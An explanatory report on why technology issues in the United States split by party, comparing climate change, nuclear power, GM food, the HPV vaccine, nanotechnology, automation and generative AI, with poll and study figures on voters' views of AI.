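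Part of the change came from where each party won its seats. In 1971 and 1972, energy and mining employed a slightly larger share of people in Democratic constituencies than in Republican ones. By 2015 and 2016, the share was three times as large in Republican constituencies as in Democratic ones. But politicians were not only reflecting local opinion. Karol looked at states with one senator from each party and found that the voting gap between the two senators grew about as much as the gap between the parties in the Senate as a whole. In a few Congresses, it was larger.

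In the early 1970s, members of Congress who were younger, female or better educated voted more often with environmentalists, just as voters with those characteristics were more likely to support environmental rules. By 2016, most of these characteristics no longer predicted how members voted, even though age and education still predicted what voters thought. Karol cautiously suggests that some politicians were no longer voting for what they believed.

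### How environmentalists and industry joined the parties

Karol attributes much of this change to organized groups. In 1976, the LCV called the Democrat Jimmy Carter "outstanding" and President Ford "hopeless", but it did not formally endorse Carter. It did endorse him in 1980, facing the prospect of a Reagan presidency, and it endorsed every later Democratic nominee through 2016. The Sierra Club, an older environmental organization, joined it in endorsing the Democratic nominee in 1984.

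In 1990, 62 percent of campaign donations from oil and gas producers and 59 percent of those from coal companies went to Republicans. Commercial banks divided their money about evenly, because Democrats controlled Congress and companies usually want access to whoever is in power. Over the next 25 years, energy companies came to give overwhelmingly to Republicans, and they did not return to their earlier split when Democrats won back Congress in 2006.

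Donations alone can't show that the groups changed the politicians, because donors may reward politicians who already agree with them. *Red, Green, and Blue* (Karol 2019) also finds that the party influenced the groups. Once environmentalists depended on Democrats, they needed the party's other allies. They came to support immigration reform, sided with labor unions on trade and joined civil rights groups in fights over judges. These commitments made it harder for conservatives who cared about rivers or forests to feel at home in the movement. LSE (2024) describes a further step, in which the groups' demands became a routine part of each party's program and leaders expected members to vote accordingly.

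Historians disagree about when a partisan split over the environment became likely. Karol emphasizes Reagan, who sided with western opponents of federal land rules. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* puts the break around 1990. It notes that Reagan praised the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and that the Senate approved it unanimously. In 1992, the Senate approved the first United Nations climate treaty with so little opposition that nobody asked for a recorded vote.

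The two accounts partly describe different groups, members of Congress and voters. The gap between the parties in the House had already widened by 11 points during the 1980s, which supports Karol's account of Congress. Among voters, the gap over environmental spending nearly closed during that decade, because Republican support rose even faster than Democratic support. It widened again only after 1990.

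AI Impacts argues that different alliances could have prevented the party split over climate change. In the 1980s, environmentalists and climate scientists worked closely with Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, and did not find a Republican of similar standing. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose climate policy. Some conservative research institutes began to publish doubts about climate science in 1991, but most others took no public position for several more years. AI Impacts thinks environmentalists could still have won some of them over.

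*A review of why did environmentalism become partisan* finds little support for this claim, because the history doesn't show what environmentalists should have done or that it would have worked. Its simpler explanation is that serious climate policy threatened the profits of a powerful industry, so conflict was likely once governments proposed such policy in the 1990s. In 1993, for example, President Clinton proposed an energy tax. It failed in Congress, and Republicans campaigned against it before winning the House the next year.

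Other countries provide some evidence against a purely economic explanation. In seven of the 17 advanced economies surveyed in 2021, people on the left and right did not differ significantly in their willingness to change how they live to limit climate change. The American gap was almost twice as wide as any other. Fossil fuels mattered to many of these economies too. But few of the countries had an oil industry as large as America's, or only two major parties for interest groups to choose between, so the comparison can't show that American environmentalists had a realistic alternative.

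### Voters followed, and kept moving

In 1997, the Clinton administration negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited greenhouse gas emissions from rich countries. Before the negotiations ended, the Senate unanimously rejected any treaty that exempted developing countries, as this one did. Surveys before and after the public debate found almost no change in overall opinion, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it. Zaller's account of public opinion predicts this split when leaders disagree and attentive voters notice.

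Gallup began asking several of its poll questions on global warming that year. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) follows the answers by party until 2016, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* gives the figures for March 2026.

| Party gap on the view that... | First poll | 2008 | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the effects of warming have already begun | 4 (1997) | 34 | 34 | 54 |
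| human activity is the main cause | 17 (2001) | 32 | 41 | 62 |
| the news exaggerates the problem | 10 (1997) | 42 | 47 | 68 |

Calculated by the formula, party explained about 3 percent of the variation in views on the cause of global warming in 2001 and about 40 percent in 2026. In 2026, 90 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans blamed human activity. Since 2001, that share had risen 20 points among Democrats and fallen 25 points among Republicans.

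The first poll was taken well after Congress had begun to divide, and after most major groups had chosen a side. This order fits the theory that voters follow politicians and groups, but it doesn't show which leaders they followed, and researchers disagree about that.

Dunlap and colleagues emphasize the organized campaign against climate science by fossil fuel companies, conservative research institutes and sympathetic media. They say it intensified when Barack Obama became president in 2009 and Congress considered limits on emissions. Between 2008 and 2010, the share of Republicans who said warming had begun to have effects fell from 42 percent to 29 percent. The share of Democrats who said so fell by only 6 points. The recession may have reduced concern in both parties.

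Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, give more weight to what Republicans heard from Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage and found that climate skepticism changed along with messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans. On this account, Gore's fame as a climate campaigner helped persuade Democrats and made climate change look like a Democratic cause to everyone else. The two explanations are compatible, since campaigning against climate policy is easier when the policy's best-known supporter leads the other party.

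Climate policies could draw support from both parties. In the 2000s, prominent Republicans such as Senator John McCain and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger supported cap and trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to pollute. Support for it became rare among Republicans in the following years.

Climate opinion has stayed split by party since. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reported that in a March survey, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted more federal action, and that the gap had not fallen below 51 points in a decade of polling. Among Republicans, however, nearly half of those under 30 said the country was doing too little, compared with 21 percent of those over 50.

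The division has also spread to particular sources of energy. Most Republicans now want the country to prioritize fossil fuels over wind and solar power, which Pew Research Center (2026) describes as a reversal of their view in 2020. Renewable energy had long been one of the few parts of climate policy that Republican voters liked.

### Nuclear power and the softening of an old dispute

Leaders of both parties supported civilian nuclear power for its first two decades. Congress encouraged companies to build plants, and in 1957 it limited their liability for accidents. Opposition grew in the 1970s, first among local activists and environmentalists. The Sierra Club turned against new plants in 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. As environmental groups joined the Democrats, they brought their suspicion of nuclear power into the party.

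The resulting party gap is real but modest, and its size depends on the question.

| Poll and question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup 2025: favor nuclear energy | 74% | 46% | 28 |
| Pew 2025: favor more nuclear plants | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| Gallup 2026: want more emphasis on nuclear power | 52% | 42% | 10 |

The Post Millennial's *Support for nuclear energy in US approaches record high* reported the first result. The second comes from Pew Research Center, and the third from Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), which let people choose more, less or the same emphasis. Some people who favor nuclear energy presumably chose "the same", so the 28-point and 10-point gaps don't show a sudden convergence between 2025 and 2026.

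Comparing answers within the 2026 survey is safer, since everyone answered the same question about six energy sources. The party gap was 59 points on wind, 49 on solar, 37 on oil, 31 on natural gas and 30 on coal. Nuclear power had the smallest gap by far, and party explained only about 1 percent of the variation in answers about it.

The share of Democrats who want more emphasis on nuclear power rose by 10 points between 2021 and 2026, while Republican support grew slowly. On Pew's question, however, the gap between the parties hardly changed. Support since 2020 had risen by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, according to Tampa Free Press' *Support For Nuclear Power Surges Across Political Divide, Reaching Nearly 6-In-10 Americans*.

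Politicians have moved closer together on nuclear power than voters have. In 2020, the Democratic platform endorsed it for the first time since 1972. In 2024, the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a bill to speed up the licensing of new reactors, and President Biden signed it. Climate change gave Democrats a reason to want electricity without carbon emissions, and Republicans already supported nuclear power. Technology companies that need power for AI data centers have since begun to support it too.

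Republicans and Democrats can agree on national policy and still disagree about where to build. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 59 percent of Republicans favored a nuclear plant in their own area, while 59 percent of Democrats opposed one. Men and women differed even more, with 67 percent of women opposed compared with 38 percent of men.

### Why did GM food not divide the parties?

American shops began to sell GM food in 1994, and GM corn and soybeans spread quickly from 1996. Critics worried about health, the environment and the power of seed companies such as Monsanto. Most scientists considered the food safe, but much of the public did not. Like the dispute over climate change, this one involved worried citizens, wealthy companies and a gap between scientific and popular opinion.

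Voters nevertheless did not split along party lines over genetically modified (GM) food. In Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* (2016), 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats said GM food was worse for health than other food. Opposition to it could appeal to Democrats who distrusted large corporations and to Republicans who distrusted experts or preferred traditional farming.

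Labeling GM products, the main policy proposal, was also popular. Consumer groups and organic food companies wanted it, and so did 93 percent of Americans in a 2013 New York Times poll. With support that high, two equal-sized parties cannot differ by more than 14 points. A label also costs most people little and lets them decide for themselves what to eat, whereas an energy tax affects everyone who heats a home or drives.

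Labeling genetically modified food was popular, but California voters narrowly rejected a labeling law in 2012 after food and seed companies spent about $46 million against it, around five times what its supporters spent. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014, by 28 votes to 2 in the state senate. Food manufacturers then asked Congress to block state labeling laws, an early parallel to the dispute over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws.

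Legislators divided along party lines more than voters did. In 2015, most House Republicans voted for a bill to stop states from requiring labels on genetically modified food, and most Democrats voted against it. But Democrats from farming states had reasons to listen to the industry. In 2016, the Republican Pat Roberts and the Democrat Debbie Stabenow, the senior members of the Senate agriculture committee, negotiated a compromise that replaced state rules with a weaker national one. It passed the House by 306 to 117 and the Senate by 63 to 30, and President Obama signed it.

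The companies that opposed labels on GM food had close ties to Republicans, since agricultural businesses gave most of their donations to that party. Those ties alone were not enough to sort voters by party. No president or presidential nominee made GM food a central cause, so most people never heard clearly which position their party favored. The compromise also removed the main subject of dispute before politicians had much time to tell them.

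### How did a vaccine become political?

US regulators approved the HPV vaccine Gardasil in June 2006. Within weeks, a federal advisory committee recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12. Its manufacturer, Merck, was already lobbying states to require it for school attendance, and in 2007 legislators in at least 24 states proposed these mandates.

In February 2007, Governor Rick Perry of Texas, a Republican, became the first prominent politician to mandate HPV vaccination, ordering it for girls entering sixth grade. Conservative religious groups generally accepted the vaccine but argued that parents should decide, particularly because the virus is sexually transmitted. Reporters noted that Perry's former chief of staff was lobbying for Merck, the vaccine's maker. Merck stopped its campaign for mandates that month, and the Texas legislature overturned the order by large majorities. In Virginia,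 by contrast, a Republican legislature passed a mandate with generous exemptions, and a Democratic governor signed it.

The sharpest conflict was among Republicans, so these events don't fit a simple story of party leaders and followers. The conflict resurfaced in 2011, when Representative Michele Bachmann attacked Perry over the order in a televised Republican presidential primary debate. For Republican voters who had never thought about HPV, the debate linked opposition to the mandate with conservative principles.

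News coverage brought such signals to people who might otherwise have learned about the vaccine from a doctor. *Controversy Undermines Support for State Mandates on the Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (Gollust and colleagues, 2010) found in an experiment that reading about the political conflict reduced support for requiring the vaccine. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), Kahan and colleagues attributed arguments for and against a mandate to invented experts whose apparent values varied. People with different values disagreed most when each argument came from the kind of expert they expected to make it, and less when the experts swapped sides.

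A comparison with hepatitis B suggests that the link to sex was not enough to cause the conflict over the HPV vaccine. Hepatitis B also spreads through sex and can cause cancer, yet nearly every state came to require the vaccine for children without a comparable national fight. In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), Kahan attributes the difference to how the HPV vaccine was introduced. Merck immediately campaigned for state legislatures to require it, for girls only, so many parents first heard of it through political news. This explanation is plausible, but the hepatitis B vaccine was also older and was given mostly to babies, which made sex less prominent.

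By 2020, only three states and the District of Columbia required the HPV vaccine for school. The vaccine still became routine, and about three-quarters of teenagers had received at least one dose by 2021. The party conflict later reached other vaccine mandates, including the decades-old measles requirement for public schools. In Pew surveys, Republican support for that requirement fell from 79 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2023, after the fights over COVID-19. Democratic support stayed at about 85 percent, so the gap grew from 7 points to 28.

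### Nanotechnology and the dispute that never came

In the 2000s, many people expected nanotechnology to become controversial, as GM food had. Polls gave its supporters hope. Few Americans knew anything about it, but those who did mostly thought its benefits outweighed its risks. According to the "familiarity hypothesis," the rest of the public would come to agree as they learned more.

In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, Kahan and colleagues tested whether balanced information would make people more favorable to nanotechnology overall. Instead, the information divided the roughly 1,850 Americans in the experiment by their values. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) reports that people with pro-commerce values tended to conclude that the benefits were greater, while those with egalitarian values tended to emphasize the risks.

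The experiment also suggests why the earlier polls were misleading. People who had chosen to learn about nanotechnology were probably already inclined to like new technology, so their enthusiasm was weak evidence of how everyone else would react. Immediate emotional reactions explained more of the variation in people's views than any other influence measured. These reactions seemed to come from general attitudes to environmental risk, which already differed between the parties.

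On this evidence, nanotechnology could have become a party issue because people's values could have divided them over it, but hardly anyone asked them to take a side. President Clinton, a Democrat, started a national research program in 2000, and President George W. Bush, a Republican, signed a law to expand it in 2003, after the House passed its version by 405 to 19. The main policy was research money, which went to universities and companies in many districts and required nothing of the public. No large movement demanded a ban, and no party leader proposed one.

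### What can five cases show?

A loud controversy with wealthy companies on one side does not always divide voters by party, as GM food shows. Nor does a difference in values, as nanotechnology shows. The HPV vaccine became a political symbol when politicians tried to require it. Nuclear power shows that a party can soften its opposition to a technology when another goal, such as lower emissions, gives it a reason to.

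It is much harder to say what made climate change different. For more than thirty years, it had allied groups in each party, famous partisan leaders, costly regulation and a threatened industry. Because it was the only one of the five issues to split strongly along party lines, comparing them can't show which of these factors caused the split. Any of them might have been essential, or several might have mattered only in combination.

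Five cases are also too few to estimate reliably how often technologies become party issues. Even if they were a random sample of all technology disputes, with one in five strongly sorted by party, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from below 1 percent to about 72 percent.

A list of famous technology disputes will tend to make party conflict look more likely than it is, because famous disputes are not a random sample. People remember climate change because the parties still fight about it, while other disputes are forgotten. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that combined DNA from different organisms. Many residents feared that dangerous new microbes would escape. The city later allowed the work under safety rules, and few voters today could say which party was on which side. Karol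 points out that reformers sometimes win over both parties, which removes the issue from politics. Other issues divide both parties internally until they are settled, as the prohibition of alcohol did before its repeal in 1933.

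## How has automation divided left and right since the 1960s?

American parties have rarely divided over automation in the way their supporters' material interests would suggest. When a machine takes over a job, the worker may lose income while the machine's owner gains. Since workers have traditionally leaned left and owners right, left-wing parties might be expected to resist or tax automation and right-wing parties to welcome it. Yet in western Europe, the workers most exposed to industrial robots became more likely to vote for the radical right.

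### A worry that both parties shared

In the early 1960s, American unemployment stayed above 5 percent even as the economy grew, and many people blamed machines. President Kennedy, a Democrat, said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation replaced workers. In 1962, Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act with votes from both parties. The act paid to retrain workers replaced by automation.

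Unions disagreed about how to respond to automation. In 1960, the dockworkers' union on the Pacific coast let shipping companies bring in new machinery in return for about $5 million a year to fund guaranteed wages and early retirement. In 1963, George Meany, head of the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, called automation a curse. The federation wanted a 35-hour week to share out the remaining work, but Kennedy's administration opposed it, so one of the sharpest disputes over automation was within the Democratic coalition.

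In March 1964, a group of academics, writers and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, named for revolutions in automation, weapons and civil rights. It argued that computer-controlled machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labor, and that millions would be unable to buy those goods because most people relied on wages. The group wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income, whether or not they worked.

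Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress later that year. Its members included Walter Reuther, president of the auto workers' union, and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work" and blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand. If output per worker grows by 3 percent a year and the labor force by 1.5 percent, for example, the economy must grow by about 4.5 percent to keep unemployment steady. On this view, the government could prevent mass unemployment by keeping demand high.

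The commission still proposed public jobs for people who could not find work and asked Congress to consider a minimum income. A minimum income also had supporters on the right. The free-market economist Milton Friedman had proposed a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. In 1969, President Nixon, a Republican, proposed a guaranteed income for families with children. His plan passed the House but failed in the Senate, where some conservatives thought it too generous and some liberals thought it too small.

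By then, automation had lost much of its urgency because unemployment had fallen below 4 percent in 1966. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, point out that telephone operators and dockworkers lost jobs to machines in the twentieth century, but growing factories and better education allowed most workers to move into better-paid jobs. The middle class's share of national income rose until the 1970s. After 1980, however, many routine middle-income jobs disappeared, and a larger share of displaced workers ended up in low-paid service jobs or out of work.

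### Did robots elect Trump?

Frey and colleagues investigated whether industrial robots, which mostly weld, assemble and package goods in factories, had increased support for Trump in 2016. The available data counted robots by industry but not by place, so the researchers estimated each area's exposure from the industries in which its people worked:

**exposure = sum over industries of (share of local workers in the industry × robots it added per thousand workers, 2011–2015)**

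If 20 percent of an area's workers make cars, and the car industry adds five robots per thousand workers while the other local industries add none, the area's exposure is 0.2 × 5, or 1. The average exposure was 0.82.

The researchers then compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

| Comparison | Extra Republican vote share per unit of exposure |
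|---|---|
| No adjustments | 2.0 points |
| Adjusted for population, jobs, industry, trade and offshoring | 1.2 points |
| Also compared only within states | 0.5 points |
| Same adjustments, with exposure predicted from local industries in 1980 | 1.3 points |

Some recent local shock might have both attracted robots and changed votes. The last method addresses this by using each area's industries in 1980, which such a shock can't have caused. But it assumes that, after the adjustments, those industries affected the change in votes only through robots. This is uncertain, since places with a long industrial history may have liked Trump's message for other reasons. A further check used robot adoption in ten European countries, but with every adjustment included, that adoption predicted American exposure too weakly to be informative.

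Using the estimate of 1.3 points, Frey and colleagues calculated that if exposure to robots had grown 95 percent less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the Electoral College by 278 to 260. But her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01 percent of the vote, and without that state she would still have lost the election. With the within-state estimate of 0.5 points, the same calculation flips only Michigan. The evidence that robots added to Trump's vote is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they decided the election.

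County results also can't show who changed their vote. Displaced workers may have turned to Trump, or their neighbors may have done so after watching the local economy decline.

### Robots and the radical right in western Europe

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) estimates individual voters' exposure to robots from the occupations that similar people would probably have held before robots spread. It combines the probability of each occupation with how easily machines could do it and how quickly the voter's country was adopting robots. A voter's current job can be a misleading measure of exposure, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot and now drives a taxi would appear unaffected.

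The voting data came from seven rounds of a survey in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job Part II* reports that exposure to automation raised the probability of voting for a radical-right party by 2.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 4.8 percent. That is an increase of more than half, but a voter with a 7.6 percent probability would still be far more likely to choose another party.

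The link remained after Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalization. Their earlier working paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019), found a similar pattern in district election results. It also found that people more exposed to automation felt less able to influence politics.

### Why didn't exposed workers turn to redistribution?

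Workers who lose income to machines have reason to support higher benefits, and automation may generate the money to pay for them. Colantone told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots are usually successful, whereas competition from imports has destroyed entire industrial districts. Left-wing parties could in principle have offered to tax the gains from automation and share them.

They may have failed to win these workers because people blamed something other than automation. *Misattributed blame* used a 2016 national survey to show that Americans whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor limits on immigration. Several other studies have found little or no connection between workers' measured risk of automation and the risk they perceive. A politician who promises to stop imports and immigration may therefore seem to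 address the problem more directly than one who promises to tax robots.

Nationalist parties also promised to restore a familiar way of life. Anelli and colleagues argue that voters could associate its loss with computers and robots as well as immigration. Stanig suspects that the decline of unions helped the right, though he considers it only one of several causes. Unions had connected factory workers to left-wing parties and given them an economic explanation for layoffs.

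There are good objections to this account. Robots spread fastest in industries that employ many men without degrees, who were also moving to the right for other reasons, and statistical adjustments may not fully account for those reasons. Some of these workers did face foreign competition, so their opposition to trade was not necessarily mistaken.

Support for nationalism and redistribution can also overlap. Trump promised in 2016 to protect Social Security and Medicare, the main public programs for retired Americans, and many radical-right parties in Europe now defend welfare benefits for citizens. Some exposed voters may have wanted both trade barriers and generous benefits. Others may simply have wanted change. In the 2016 exit polls, Trump led Clinton by 82 percent to 14 percent on bringing change, a natural advantage for a candidate when the other party holds the presidency.

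### Generative AI reaches office workers

Industrial robots mainly replaced manual routines in factories. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, can do many of the tasks of lawyers, programmers and administrators. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, measured how much it could affect different jobs with an index that sorts an occupation's tasks into three groups:

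**exposure = share of tasks AI can speed up directly + ½ × share it can speed up with extra software**

A task counts as exposed if AI would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Tasks that would also require extra software count half. If AI could speed up three of a job's ten tasks this much directly and four more with extra software, the job's exposure would be 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. The index doesn't measure whether the worker would become more productive or lose their job.

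Democrats work in occupations slightly more exposed to AI, with average exposure scores of 0.459 for Democrats and 0.433 for Republicans in late 2025. They also use AI more at work. Bloom and Makridis analyzed 34,749 responses from 17,369 workers in a Gallup panel, assigning independents to the party they had most recently named. In mid-2024, 13.2 percent of Democrats and 9.6 percent of Republicans used AI at work at least several times a week. By the end of 2025, the shares had risen to 27.8 and 22.5 percent.

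Most of this gap comes from education and the kinds of work people do, as the averages for the whole period show.

| Accounting for | Democratic lead in frequent AI use |
|---|---|
| Survey date only | 4.8 points |
| Industry | 2.3 points |
| Occupation | 1.6 points |
| Education | 0.8 points, not statistically significant |
| All of these and personal characteristics | −2.1 points |

Education has such a large effect because 57 percent of the Democrats in the sample had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of the Republicans. Graduates were 16.2 points more likely than people without any college education to use AI often. The 27-point difference in college degrees would by itself produce a gap of about 4.4 points in frequent AI use, almost the whole Democratic lead. Among workers with similar backgrounds and jobs, Republicans used AI slightly more.

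Party loyalty therefore does not seem to explain who uses AI at work. The raw difference could still matter politically, because Democratic politicians have more supporters whose work depends on AI. Those supporters might prefer help adapting to AI over efforts to stop it, or they might turn against it if it starts to replace graduates.

So far, the evidence on job losses from AI is mixed. Bloom and Makridis cite American payroll data in which employment fell among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, relative to other workers, but they also cite a Danish study that found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. In their own data through 2025, 14.1 percent of Democrats and 13.1 percent of Republicans thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference small enough to be chance. They found a gap of 4.2 points in early 2026, so beliefs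 about job loss may have begun to sort by party, even though AI use has not after accounting for education.

European evidence suggests that office workers may not repeat the political shift of factory workers. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. The paper's explanation is that these workers expect AI to raise their earnings. If they turn out to be wrong, the pattern could reverse.

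Exposure to AI can change policy views in different ways. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia report an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. People who used generative AI did not feel more at risk and came to like the technology more, but they also moved to the left on social policy. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and other researchers in which workers watched videos of language models doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. A party that wants the votes of worried office workers may therefore need policies aimed at AI itself.

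### Four beliefs about who will lose

People's expectations about AI may matter as much as their jobs, as the survey by Borwein and colleagues suggested. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, they grouped its 6,056 participants by how they expected AI to affect workers, companies and consumers. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden groups whose members tend to answer several questions in the same way. The method treats the population as a mixture of types:

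**P(a person's answers) = Σ πₖ × P(answer 1 | type k) × P(answer 2 | type k) × …**

Here πₖ is the share of people who belong to type k, and the sum runs over all the types. A computer searches for the shares and probabilities that best fit the survey. The multiplication assumes that among people of the same type, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others.

Suppose pessimists and optimists are equally common. Among pessimists, 80 percent expect AI to replace workers and 70 percent expect it to lower wages. Among optimists, 20 percent and 30 percent do. The probability of giving both answers is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for a pessimist and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for an optimist. Someone who gives both answers therefore has a 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 90 percent, chance of being a pessimist.

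Borwein's team found four types of people, whom Magistro (2026) calls Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains in *Mapping the Mindsets*. Complementers think AI will make workers more productive, Substituters think it will replace them, and Uncertains don't know what to expect. Magistro says Skeptics doubt AI's promised effects, while the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* says they lack decisive views.

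| | Complementers | Substituters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect on workers | Better skills, higher wages | Fewer jobs, lower wages |
| Preferred policies | Retraining, education, insurance against lower wages | Automation taxes, strict AI rules, limits on immigration |
| Party they lean towards in the US | Democratic | Republican |

The Substituters support limits on both immigration and machines, which resembles the reaction to industrial robots. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) reports that Quebec's nationalist Parti Québécois instead proposed using robots and automation to replace immigrant workers. A nationalist party can therefore support automation if it presents machines as an alternative to foreigners.

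These party links are only tendencies. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports that people in every party ranked retraining first and more regulation second among responses to job loss. The survey took place in November 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office and made rapid AI development a priority. If Republicans have since followed his lead, fewer of them may now be Substituters. Magistro plans four new surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months to test how such beliefs change.

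Political leaders may not share their voters' beliefs about AI's economic effects. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and found systematic differences in how the two groups expected AI to affect companies, consumers and workers. Politicians who expect AI to help workers may underestimate voters' demand for protection.

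### Would people accept job losses for lower prices?

In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues examined this question with an experiment that compared AI with moving work abroad (offshoring). They used a conjoint design, which shows people scenarios whose features vary at random. One scenario might combine AI, fewer jobs and lower prices, while another combines offshoring, more jobs and higher prices. Researchers can estimate how much a feature matters by comparing average support for scenarios with and without it.

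Changes in prices affected people's answers at least as much as changes in jobs. Automation may therefore face less opposition than unions expect if it makes goods cheaper, and more if companies keep the savings. The preference for AI over offshoring was clearest among Democrats. Although their party is closer to unions, they were generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers, while Republicans became more skeptical when it threatened jobs.

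### What unions and politicians now propose

Unions mostly want control over how companies introduce AI. In October 2025, the AFL-CIO called for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and training designed with workers. Some unions go further to protect particular jobs. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, supported a 2023 California bill that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. Legislators from both parties voted for it, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it.

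Republican leaders have sometimes sided with unions too. In December 2024, President-elect Trump supported East Coast dockworkers in a dispute over automated port machinery, saying the savings did not justify the harm to workers. Seven months later, his administration promised in *America's AI Action Plan* to put workers first, but the plan relied mainly on training workers and studying AI's effects, while removing obstacles to AI development.

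The most ambitious proposals come from the left. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The estimate is weak because it came from asking ChatGPT which jobs were at risk. Sanders proposed a 32-hour work week with no cut in pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and a share of profits for employees.

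In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, announced a bill to halt construction of AI data centers while the government sets up reviews of AI products. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that the plan would also give the public 50 percent ownership of the largest American AI companies through a state investment fund. *The Triple Revolution* had proposed paying people an income when machines took their jobs. Public ownership would instead give people a claim on the profits, which could grow even as wages fell.

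Less costly measures have attracted support from both parties. In November 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced a bill requiring large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor every three months. The bill would give both parties a common count of the jobs lost, but it would not stop companies from replacing workers.

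## How have American voters' views of AI shifted by party?

In 2021, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters. By 2025 the parties were about equally worried, and in 2026 polls Democrats are usually more worried. The longest record comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

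| More concerned than excited | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | mid-40s | 37% |
| Summer 2023 | 46% | 59% | 52% |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 50% |

Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, give the party figures for all three years except the 2021 Republican figure. That figure is an estimate based on Tech Brew's (2025) report that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned.

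Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by about 15 points in both parties, so the gap between them hardly changed. Nearly all of the increase came in a few months. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 percent the following summer. After that, concern rose 5 points among Democrats and fell 9 points among Republicans, so the national figure changed little.

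Pew asked again in June 2026 and found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Its report, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), breaks this result down by age but not by party. If only Democrats had changed their minds since 2025, concern among them would have had to rise about 4 points, to 55 percent, to produce the 2-point national increase. The gap between the parties would be even wider if Republicans had become less concerned.

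A similar question from February 2026 does have a party split. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Based on these figures, party explains less than half of 1 percent of the variation in answers.

### Does worry follow the White House?

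The shift in worry may be another sign that people are more comfortable with AI when their own party is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from before and after Donald Trump, a Republican, replaced Joe Biden, a Democrat, in January 2025. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70 percent in 2024 to 61 percent by February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 percent to 74 percent.

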